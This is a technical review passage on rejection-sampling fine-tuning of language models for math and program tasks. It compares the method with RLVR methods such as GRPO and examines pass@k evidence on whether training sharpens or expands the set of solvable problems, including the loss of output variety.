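When the test problems were grouped by how often the base model solved them, accuracy rose in every group. It rose most on problems the base model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts, and less on those it solved in under 25%. This is the pattern expected from sharpening, but group averages cannot rule out that fine-tuning made a few problems newly solvable.

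Majority voting, which takes a model's most common final answer over many attempts, can raise accuracy more than fine-tuning on correct solutions does. Without any fine-tuning, PaLM 2-L reached 44.0% on MATH by voting over 64 samples, compared with 41.9% in a single attempt after three rounds of fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B reached 48.7% by voting over 100 samples before RFT, compared with 41.7% in a single attempt after it. In both cases, the model's most common answer before this training was correct on more problems than the trained model solved in one attempt, so the whole gain could have come from giving that answer more reliably.

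But majority-vote accuracy also rose, from 44.0% to 48.8% for PaLM 2-L and from 48.7% to 52.7% for LLaMA-7B. On some problems, training must have changed the most common answer from a wrong one to the right one, which it could not have done only by making the model's most common answers more frequent.

### Correcting the surplus of easy problems

Singh and colleagues' cap of 10 solutions per problem only partly corrects the surplus of easy problems. In 2024, Tong and colleagues tested two stronger corrections in DART-Math. The first keeps sampling until each problem has 40 correct solutions. The second makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the share of attempts that fail, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Their control was ordinary RFT with an equal number of attempts at every problem and a training set of the same size, about 590,000 solutions.

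On MATH, the second correction raised accuracy from 38.7% to 45.5% for Mistral-7B and from 39.7% to 46.6% for Llama3-8B. On GSM8K, where few problems are hard enough to be left out of the training set, it made accuracy slightly worse. When Tong and colleagues gave ordinary RFT at least one solution to every problem, results on MATH barely changed, so including the hard problems is not enough on its own. Drawing the roughly 150 million samples for the full correction took the equivalent of 160 days on a single A100 graphics processor.

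The correction's benefit is less clear for a model learning from its own samples. A single model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, wrote all the solutions, so Mistral and Llama were trained on a teacher's samples. The closest case to an own-sample test is DeepSeekMath-7B, which is from the same family as the sampler. The second correction raised its accuracy on MATH only from 53.0% to 53.6%. Tong and colleagues think that during its extensive mathematical pre-training, this model had already learned most of what the training problems could add. If so, new problems would have helped it more than a better mix of solutions to the old ones.

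### What the check contributes

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Suppose a problem asks how many pens there are in 2 boxes of 2 pens each, and a model writes 2 + 2 = 4. The solution passes the answer check, and it also passes the Python check that Yuan and colleagues added, because the calculation is correct. A model that learns from this solution to add the two numbers will answer 5 instead of 6 when there are 3 boxes of 2 pens.

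Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model produces them in 2% of its attempts at any problem. If it also solves a problem properly in 50% of its attempts, about 4% of the solutions that pass the filter are flawed. If it solves a problem properly in only 1% of its attempts, two thirds are flawed. Any method that collects more solutions to hard problems, as DART-Math does, would therefore also collect more flawed ones.

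Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to get more solutions. More of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained on temperature-zero solutions. The written working also gradually turned into nonsense, and the model stopped improving. Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.7 without this collapse. Their models were far more accurate to begin with, so a smaller share of the correct answers they kept probably came from wrong reasoning.

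Even so, the filter seems to select for better reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's (p = 0.039). The test was small, however, random guessing succeeds on a fifth of five-option questions, and judging explanations for these questions is partly a matter of taste.

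The baselines in these experiments are human solutions or no fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy gain comes from the check and how much comes from training on the model's own text. Separating the two would require training a second model on the same number of unfiltered samples.

In theory, the average training step on a model's own unfiltered samples is zero if they are drawn at temperature 1. Samples drawn at a lower temperature overrepresent the model's more likely tokens, and a model that fits them perfectly behaves like the original model at that lower temperature. This can raise accuracy when the test samples at temperature 1, but it doesn't change scores at temperature zero, because the most probable token at each step stays the same. Singh and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both tested at temperature zero, so this effect alone should not explain their gains.

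The check is therefore the most likely source of Singh and colleagues' results. Yuan and colleagues' results may also have another source. They trained their final model from the pre-trained one again, using several solutions to each problem, while the baseline was trained on only one. Training on several solutions may reduce overfitting even if some of them are wrong.

As models improve, the check also removes fewer solutions on a given set of problems. In *LightReasoner* (2025), which uses RFT as its baseline, each base model writes one solution to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and between 4,000 and 7,000 of these solutions pass the check, depending on the model. At 7,000, the check removes about 6%, so the filtered and unfiltered training sets would be nearly the same.

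### Comparison with reinforcement learning

RLVR became the standard way to train reasoning models after DeepSeek used GRPO for R1. Unlike RFT, RLVR also learns from failed attempts, which raised the question of what it gains from them. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a pool of about 860,000 math problems. In each iteration, the current model wrote 4 solutions to each of 1,024 problems and then trained on them. The paper's version of RFT is RAFT with a right-or-wrong check, which amounts to expert iteration in many small rounds.

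Over the several training steps in each iteration, the model drifts from the version that generated its samples. A variant called RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It also stops raising a token's probability once that ratio exceeds a set limit. Using the weights without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

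The table shows accuracy averaged over three benchmarks: 500 problems from MATH, Minerva Math, and the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
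| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieves 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the LLaMA model, while RAFT++ achieves 99% and 95%. Training on correct solutions alone is therefore enough for most of the improvement, at least on benchmarks like these and with a model that solves many of the training problems. However, only RAFT++ nearly matches GRPO, and most published RFT recipes lack its correction. They also sample in a few large rounds, so the model drifts further from its samples than it does here.

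The rise from 23.6% to over 50% may also overstate the improvement in math ability. Xiong and colleagues tested at temperature 1, which lowers accuracy more for an untrained model than for one whose answers have become less random through training. The Qwen model also had no instruction training, so part of the gain may come from learning to follow the chat format and to put the final answer where the checker can read it.

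In further experiments on the LLaMA model, leaving out the problems on which every attempt failed improved plain REINFORCE more than any other single change, while dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little. This version of REINFORCE gives a correct solution a weight of +1 and a wrong one −1. If all four attempts at a problem fail, training makes those four texts less likely without indicating what to write instead. Over unlimited samples these effects would average out, but with four they are mostly noise. GRPO gives such problems no weight, and Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that this is its main advantage over plain REINFORCE. RFT shares this advantage because it also gives them no weight.

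Failed attempts did help later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations (some 400,000 generated solutions), but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to falling entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. As entropy falls, the four attempts at a problem become more alike and produce fewer new solutions. Raising the limit on how much RAFT++ could increase a token's probability kept entropy steady for longer and improved the LLaMA model's performance late in training.

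### Gains on recent models

Others have tried to use failed attempts within ordinary fine-tuning or without the usual kind of RLVR. An early example for mathematics is *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), whose full title reports an eightfold gain in efficiency. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajFusion, which keeps next-token prediction and changes only the training text. It places one or more wrong solutions before a correct one and follows each wrong solution with a short remark that something needs fixing. Problems with more frequent and more varied errors get more wrong solutions, and problems without errors are treated as in ordinary RFT.

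With 100,000 training examples, Llama3-8B scored 48.5% on MATH after ordinary RFT and 51.4% after TrajFusion, while DeepSeekMath-7B scored 56.2% and 59.1%. TrajFusion's advantage was larger with 15,000 examples, at 7 points for Llama3-8B and 4 for DeepSeekMath-7B. Training on wrong solutions with different final answers helped more than training on repetitions of the same mistake, which suggests that the errors themselves carry information. But some of the gain may come from trying twice, because a model trained this way can make a mistake, notice it and start again within one response, which is still scored as one attempt under pass@1.

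Results on AIME are harder to interpret. In one comparison on the 2024 contest, TrajFusion scored 23.3% and ordinary RFT scored 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. Averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, both methods scored 15.6%. Deng and colleagues took all their solutions from teacher models, so ordinary RFT's scores here are weak evidence of how much a model can gain from its own solutions.

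In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with extensive instruction training, and first trained a copy of it on longer solutions in which the model had checked and revised its own work. The copy attempted 5,000 further problems, with extra attempts at the ones it failed. They then trained the original model on only the copy's correct solutions.

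Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 74.4% on 500 MATH problems, a difference of one problem, and fell from 91.7% to 90.6% on GSM8K. On five other benchmarks, the changes ranged from a gain of 4.5 points on word problems with tables to a loss of 7.5 points on a small set of contest problems. Combining these solutions with the longer ones from the first stage brought the MATH score to between 75.2% and 76.6% when each solution was marked with the stage it came from. With 15,000 solutions from a stronger model, the MATH score was 84.2%, so the benchmark still had room for improvement.

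The gain from a model's own correct solutions ranges from nearly 29 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about zero for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Instruction training had already taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write solutions in the expected form and to favor the approaches that usually work for it, which is a large part of what RFT can teach. The amount of training also differed between studies. Liu, Huang and colleagues made one pass over 5,000 problems, while Xiong and colleagues kept drawing new samples from an improving model over a far larger pool, and roughly doubled the accuracy of a LLaMA model that had also had instruction training. For a small model that already has good instruction training, a single round on a few thousand familiar problems adds between 0 and 2 points on MATH.

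## Tests with many attempts per problem: does the solvable set grow?

Sharpening and expansion can both raise pass@1, so researchers compare the pass@k of the base and trained models as k grows. The base model catches up at large k after pure sharpening, but the trained model should keep part of its lead after expansion. The curves can also cross, in which case the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts.

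Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves the easy ones in 20% of its attempts and the hard ones in 2%. After training, it solves the easy ones in 90% of its attempts and the hard ones in 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%, because the chance of solving a hard problem at least once in 128 attempts drops from 92% to 12%.

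Pass@k is an average over problems, so it can also hide changes. If training makes five problems solvable and five others unsolvable, the score at large k stays the same. An unchanged score therefore means that the solvable set has not grown, although its members may have changed.

### The result for RLVR

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on models trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B against versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems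 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They also compared results on individual AIME 2024 problems. The base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved, so the averages did not obscure many new successes. For two AIME problems, they measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model and found them about as probable as the solutions the base model tends to write. Two problems are a small sample, but the result is consistent with sharpening.

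The base model stayed ahead at large k even when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The higher temperature helped the trained model slightly, so the similarity of its attempts explains at most part of the gap.

There is reason to expect a similar result from RFT, because the average first training step on a batch is the same with or without a penalty on failures. But the methods can diverge over hundreds of steps. When RLVR makes a failed solution less probable, it may also suppress correct solutions that share most of their text with it. RFT has no such penalty, although raising the probability of some solutions necessarily lowers the probability of others. RFT also typically trains for several passes on a fixed set of solutions, which may narrow the model's range of solutions in a different way. Imitating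 correct solutions doesn't always make the curves cross, since a model distilled from a stronger one in the same study stayed above its base model throughout. The effect at large k of RFT on a model's own samples therefore has to be measured separately.

### Self-training on math problems and logic puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 4B for three rounds on its own solutions. Their method is related to RFT but uses no known answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem and judges each one 16 times. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of solutions judged correct relative to those judged wrong.

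| Test | Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | Base | 75.8 | 93.8 |
| 500 MATH problems | After three rounds | 78.3 | 94.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Base | 31.0 | 78.0 |
| Logic puzzles | After three rounds | 44.1 | 78.8 |

In both tests, pass@1 rose and pass@32 hardly moved. The change from 93.8% to 94.0% is one problem. Qi and colleagues interpret these results as sharpening, which is plausible, but neither test could have revealed much expansion of the solvable set. On MATH, the base model left only about 31 problems unsolved after 32 attempts each, so there was little room for improvement. The limit of 32 attempts is also low, because a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem solves it within 32 attempts only 28% of the time.

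The puzzles leave more room for improvement, but guessing distorts their pass@32. Each puzzle describes two to eight people, and the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers. Labeling people at random would score about 7% at pass@1 and about 60% at pass@32, averaged over the seven puzzle sizes. Much of the base model's 78% could therefore come from guesses, and a real gain in reasoning might barely change the figure.

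### String programs with an exact check

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested own-sample RFT itself on a task where guessing matters less. The model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as "Zoe Lee" becoming "L" and "Al Roy" becoming "R", and has to write a short program that performs it. A program counts as correct only if it also gives exactly the right output on further examples the model has not seen.

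The base model was Qwen3-4B after some fine-tuning on such tasks. In each of two rounds, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next model on the programs that passed. The table shows the results of one training run on two sets of 200 test tasks. Programs in the easier set have up to three parts, as in training, while those in the harder set have up to four.

| Model | Easier set, pass@8 (%) | Easier set, pass@64 (%) | Harder set, pass@8 (%) | Harder set, pass@64 (%) |
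|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The base and trained models' curves cross, as they do for RLVR. The trained model scored 7 to 8 points higher than the base model with eight attempts per task, but 5 to 6.5 points lower with 64. On the easier set, moving from 8 attempts to 64 raised the base model's score by 22 points and the trained model's by only 8.5. This narrowing happened even though the training data became more varied, with the average number of distinct correct programs per solved task rising from 2.8 to 4.1.

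Strozzi repeated the training three more times with different random seeds. In all four runs, the trained model solved fewer tasks than the base model at 64 attempts on both sets, by margins of 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. Strozzi ran the 64-attempt test only once per model, so the smallest margin could be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the trained model did worse in every run.

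Gains at eight attempts were also smaller in the second round. Averaged over the four runs, the first round added 7.2 points on the easier set and the second added 1.9. On the harder set, the two rounds added 5.1 and 2.8 points.

The crossing may not generalize to other recipes or tasks. Strozzi trained each round only on that round's new programs, partly to make any loss of variety easy to see. Many RFT recipes mix in human-written solutions or start again from the original model, and they may lose less variety. Strozzi's tasks also come from one small artificial language.

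### How an untrained model can appear to expand

Comparing each problem's pass rate before and after training avoids the weakness of averages. However, each pass rate is estimated from a limited number of samples, so random variation between the two estimates can look like a change in the model.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring expansion by taking the problems that the base model failed on all k attempts and counting the share that the trained model solves at least once. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B. The model made 128 attempts at each of the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, and failed 25 of the problems on every attempt. When the same model was evaluated again, it solved 7 of those 25, so the measure showed a 28% expansion with no training between the two evaluations.

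In all seven cases, the second evaluation contained exactly one correct solution in 128 attempts. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.5%, the chance that 128 attempts all fail is 0.995^128, or 53%, and the chance that another 128 include a success is 47%. So almost half of such problems that look unsolvable in the first evaluation will look newly solved in the second, even if the pass rate hasn't changed. Problems that move in the other direction don't offset this, because the rule applies only to problems with no successes in the first evaluation. It therefore excluded at least two problems in this comparison that went from one or two successes to none.

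Xu and colleagues could repeat the check without new evaluations, because each of their training runs began with an evaluation of the untrained model. Their eleven evaluations give 110 ways to choose one as "before" and another as "after". Across these pairs, the average rate of apparent expansion was 17.6%, and the highest was 36.4%. Under the same rule, their run of own-sample RFT scored 32.0%, which is within the range that an untrained model can reach by chance.

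Requiring two successes after training instead of one does not reliably remove false cases. It removes all seven in the first comparison, but over the 110 comparisons the untrained model still "expands" by 5.8% on average. The rate approaches zero only when the rule requires five successes, and a rule that strict would miss many real but small improvements.

Xu and colleagues calculated the false rate from each problem's observed pass rate and got 4.4% for the two-success rule. This is too low because the calculation assigns a pass rate of zero to every problem with no observed successes, when some of these problems have a small positive one. Measuring the false rate instead takes many evaluations. With only four, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used.

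### Pooling the untrained model's attempts

Xu and colleagues solved this by combining all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. They then used Fisher's exact test to compare the trained model's 128 attempts on each problem with the untrained model's 1,408.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solves it once in 128. If training changed nothing, all 1,536 attempts come from the same distribution, and the success is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it falls among the trained model's 128 is 128/1,536, or 1 in 12, so one success is weak evidence that training changed anything. The chance that two successes both fall there is 128/1,536 × 127/1,535, or about 0.7%. For three, it is below 0.1%.

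Since the test runs on 60 problems, a few would pass an ordinary 5% threshold by luck. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than 5% of the reported improvements on average. To check the procedure, they treated each of the eleven evaluations in turn as the "after" measurement, and each time found no improvement on any problem.

The test has limited power on hard problems. If a problem had zero successes before training and training raised its true pass rate to 2.4%, the test would detect the improvement about 80% of the time. If the new pass rate were 1%, the test would detect it 37% of the time.

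### Own samples and teacher samples on AIME

With this test, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training solutions. Each run lasted three rounds, with 256 training problems per round and at most one solution per problem. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. The runs differed mainly in where the solutions came from:

- In own-sample RFT, Qwen3-8B wrote four solutions to each problem, and a check against the known answer selected the correct ones.
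- In majority-vote training, Qwen3-8B wrote eight solutions and learned from one that agreed with its most common answer. No known answers were involved, and the most common answer was right on 70% to 81% of the problems.
- In teacher-sample RFT, the solutions came from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, and passed the same answer check as in own-sample RFT.

The table shows how many AIME problems each run significantly improved on, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 attempts.

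| Training solutions | Accuracy before and after (%) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1 to 5 times (12 problems) | Solved more often (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, known answers | 17.7 → 19.5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Own, majority vote, run 1 | 18.0 → 21.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Own, majority vote, run 2 | 17.8 → 16.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Own, majority vote, run 3 | 17.9 → 18.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Teacher, run 1 | 18.0 → 31.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
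| Teacher, run 2 | 17.7 → 32.4 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 3 | 17.7 → 33.5 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved rarely or never, 0 to 2 improved per run after training on the model's own solutions, compared with 8 to 11 after training on the teacher's. Only one AIME run used own-sample RFT in the strict sense, which checks solutions against known answers, and two of the 22 problems improved. The difference between that run and the teacher runs is still statistically significant (p = 0.0078). Under a stricter correction for multiple tests, 6 or 7 problems per teacher run still count as improved, as do the same two for own-sample RFT.

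The teacher's lead on the hard problems might only reflect its larger overall gain, so Xu and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for each method's gain on the other 38 problems. The teacher still increased the odds of success on the 22 hard problems by nearly seven times as much as own-sample RFT did, so its advantage is concentrated on the problems that were hardest for the base model.

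The regression also suggests that own-sample RFT helped on these problems, where the odds of success rose about three times as much as on the others. Part of that difference could be chance, because Xu and colleagues selected the 22 problems for their few successes, and a fresh sample will tend to contain slightly more of them. In any case, tripling a pass rate of at most 0.36% raises it to only about 1%, which a test with 128 attempts can easily miss.

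Most of the teacher's lead comes from problems that the untrained model occasionally solved, and improving those counts as sharpening under the definition used here. Only the ten problems with no success in 1,408 attempts can show expansion, and the evidence from them is inconclusive. Training on the teacher's samples improved 5 of the ten in at least one run, and training on the model's own samples improved 2. With so few problems, a difference of that size can easily arise by chance (p = 0.35).

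Xu and colleagues also write that no self-training run produced more than one correct sample on any of the ten problems. This conflicts with their results, which list one significant improvement among the ten for own-sample RFT and one for majority-vote training. An improvement from zero correct samples counts as significant only if the trained model produces at least two. The safest reading is that own-sample training had at most a slight effect on these problems, and that a slight effect is about what the test can detect.

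Some of the AIME problems may also have been in the model's pre-training data. Ten of the 22 hard problems avoid this risk because they come from the 2026 contest, which took place after Qwen3-8B's training data ends. Training on the teacher's samples improved results on 6 of these ten, and training on the model's own samples improved results on 2. This difference is in the same direction as before but is not significant either (p = 0.17).

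### Solved problems that training lost

AIME is too hard to show losses, because Qwen3-8B solves only eight of the 60 problems at least half the time. To look for losses, Xu and colleagues assembled 1,163 MATH problems that the model solved in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its attempts. None of these problems appeared in the training data, so any change came through the shared parameters. To avoid counting small fluctuations, they classed a problem as lost only if its pass rate fell from at least 50% before training to below 41% afterwards, and as gained only if it rose from below 50% to at least 59%.

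Own-sample RFT raised average accuracy on this set from 55.0% to 60.6%. It gained 149 problems and lost 106, about 15% of those the model had solved at least half the time before training. Majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. Most of these changes are real, since re-evaluating the untrained model the same number of times produces only about 10 gains and 8 losses. Of the 106 problems that own-sample RFT lost, 58 dropped by more than 23.4 points, the largest change on any problem in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

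A problem whose pass rate falls from 60% to 30% counts as lost, but the model will still almost certainly solve it in 128 attempts, so these losses do not show that the solvable set shrank. They do show that a higher average can hide considerable damage to single-attempt reliability. They also show how far real training is from an ideal round of RFT, which would not lower the pass rate on any problem. Xu and colleagues chose problems near the 50% line to make such changes visible. On an ordinary sample of 200 MATH problems, own-sample RFT gained two and lost one.

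The size of the losses varied between training runs. Own-sample RFT gained more than it lost in all three runs scored on the same 175 problems, with 45 to 74 losses for every 100 gains. Majority-vote training lost more than it gained in two of its three runs. Checking against known answers therefore seems to make the outcome more dependable, although three runs per method are few.

Scoring a single temperature-zero solution per problem can show losses where there are none. In theory such a solution never changes, but small numerical differences arise when a server processes many requests together, and one different token can change the rest of the solution. By this measure, the untrained model "lost" nine of 200 MATH problems and "gained" six. Sending requests one at a time removed three quarters of these changes.

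The other is a fixed limit on solution length. The model trained on the teacher's samples appeared to lose 177 of the 1,163 problems, more than any other model. But it had learned the teacher's wordy style, and the share of its solutions cut off at 2,048 tokens rose from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. Among solutions that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. The second figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, since solutions to easier problems are more likely to finish, but it makes a real loss that large doubtful. On AIME, where the limit was 8,192 tokens, 36% to 46% of the teacher-trained models' solutions were still cut off, so the table above may understate what they can solve.

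### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k at large k, possibly more for the base model, because its answers usually vary more. If training makes the model give the same wrong answer every time, it loses its lucky guesses, and pass@128 falls even though its reasoning is no worse.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from guessing by reading solutions to problems with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and it reached the correct answer with sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so on five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model on four of six. Guessing therefore seems to explain little of the base model's success on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny.

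Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning before the answer) and the answer are correct, then applies the usual pass@k formula. They had a language model judge the reasoning because there were thousands of solutions, too many to check by hand. On AIME problems, their RLVR-trained model stayed ahead of its base model even at large k, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found with ordinary pass@k.

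The weight this reversal deserves depends on the judge. If a model produces ten flawed solutions with the right answer, and the judge independently has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, there is about a 40% chance that it accepts at least one. A large k therefore increases the effect of the judge's errors as well as that of lucky guesses. A judge may also reject sound reasoning that is poorly written, which would count against a base model that has not learned to present its work clearly.

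A weak check can inflate pass@k, as Strozzi's string-program tasks show. In 64 attempts per task, the base model found a program that fit the two visible examples on 79.0% of the easier tasks, but it found one that also worked on the hidden examples on only 68.0%. Checking only the visible examples would have overstated its pass@64 by 11 percentage points. The crossing appears with the full check, so programs that fit only the visible examples cannot explain it.

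### What zero successes can prove

If a model fails a problem k times in a row, its pass rate on that problem could still be as high as about 3/k, at 95% confidence. This limit is 2.3% for 128 failures and 0.2% for 1,408. Even the ten AIME problems that Qwen3-8B never solved may therefore have a pass rate of one in 500.

Whether an improvement counts as expansion or sharpening can depend on how many of the untrained model's attempts are included. In the evaluation just before the first teacher run, the untrained model failed one AIME 2025 problem in all 128 attempts. After training, the model solved it 49 times out of 128, which counts as expansion compared with that evaluation alone. In two other evaluations, however, the untrained model had solved the same problem once, so the improvement counts as sharpening when those attempts are included. Under either label, the model went from almost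 never solving the problem to solving it 38% of the time.

Small test groups can mislead in the same way. When Strozzi sorted the programs by structure, the base model solved nothing in some groups, but each of these contained only three to five tasks. With more tasks, it solved between 5% and 38% of them. A rise from zero in one of the small groups would have looked like a new ability, even though the base model already had it.

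The issue also affects benchmarks built from problems that models fail. *MATH-Beyond* collects math problems that common open models do not solve even with many attempts, so that a success after training can count as going beyond the base model. This avoids the shortage of unsolved problems that limits tests on MATH. But it also selects problems that the models failed by chance. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 attempts in a row. If the problem is included because of such a run, the same untrained model still has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in another 1,000 attempts. A fair comparison therefore has to give the base model new attempts after the problems are chosen.

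All the self-training results here come from open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained for two or three rounds. Xu and colleagues trained for about 270 steps on problems much easier than AIME. Qwen3-8B could already solve 80% to 86% of them within four attempts, so training on them may not help much with the hardest contest questions. A longer program on harder problems could turn out differently. Strozzi points to ProRL, an RLVR project with thousands of training steps on varied tasks, which reported higher pass@k at every k and successes on problems where the base model had failed every attempt. Strozzi's own results suggest sampling the base model more on those problems before treating the successes as new abilities.

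## Loss of variety in solutions, and training that preserves it

Training can improve a model's success rate on single attempts but reduce its chance of solving a problem in several attempts, if it makes the model give nearly the same answer every time. Suppose that on each of two test problems, a base model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in the other 60%. After training, it gives the right answer in 95% of its attempts at the first problem but only 1% at the second. Average pass@1 rises from 40% to 48%, but average pass@8 falls from 98% to 54% because eight attempts at the second problem nearly always repeat the same mistake. RFT never trains on a wrong answer, but a model that learns to give less varied answers on its training problems may also do so on other problems, including those where its most frequent answer is wrong.

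### Longer fine-tuning, narrower output

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, followed this process in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, over ten passes through a set of worked solutions from the MetaMath collection. The solutions were not the model's own, so the experiment concerns imitation in general. At several points in training, they had the model write 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and measured variety in three ways:

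- the share of distinct final answers among the 100
- the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations
- how far apart the solutions were in meaning, judged by comparing numerical representations of the texts

All three fell as training went on. The model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem, as well as a single answer. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

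Pass rates on individual problems also moved towards 0 and 1, as in the example above. Dang and colleagues relate this to pass@k with an inequality. If m is the average failure rate and v is the variance of the pass rate across problems, then for k of 2 or more:

pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

In the example, m improves from 0.6 to 0.52, but v rises from 0 to 0.22. The formula is exact for k = 2, where pass@2 drops from 64% to 51%. For larger k it gives only a loose upper bound, so it shows why uneven pass rates hurt but not by how much. At k = 8, the bound after training is 94%, while the true pass@8 is 54%.

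Their remedy is to average each parameter across two versions of the model, one saved after the first pass and one saved late in training. This almost completely restored pass@k and also raised pass@1. Sampling the late model at a higher temperature did not work as well. It made the attempts more varied but less accurate on average, and it did not reach the pass@k of the final averaged model at any point in training. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data. Most of these tests used models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues leave open whether the method has drawbacks at larger scale.

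### Where the evidence conflicts

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found no consistent sign of the same collapse. They compared the pass@k of four models before and after training, at k = 1, 5 and 10, on small contest benchmarks. Three were trained with RLVR. The fourth, S1.1-7B, was trained by ordinary fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek's R1, and its pass@k rose at all three values of k. On AIME 2024, its pass@1 rose by 5.7 points and its pass@10 by 13.5.

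Hochlehnert and colleagues write that pass@k dropped only where pass@1 also dropped, but their figures include exceptions. The RLVR model II-Thought gained 2.5 points in pass@1 on AIME 2024 but lost 3.6 in pass@10. DeepScaleR, another RLVR model, gained 6.1 points in pass@1 and lost 1.7 in pass@10 on a 40-problem contest set. Each loss amounts to about one problem, and the paper also reports that pass@1 on such small benchmarks varies by 5 points or more between repeated evaluations of one model. The comparison is therefore too noisy to establish or rule out a collapse.

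The limit of ten attempts also matters, because the curves in Yue and colleagues' comparisons crossed only at tens or hundreds of attempts. The starting point matters too, because the three RLVR models were trained from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and much of the narrowing may have happened during that fine-tuning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, support this explanation with evidence from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose intermediate versions are public. They drew 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, and later reinforcement learning restored about 4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base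 model preserved 93% of its variety. If a study starts from a distilled model, most of the variety would therefore already be gone before the study's own training begins.

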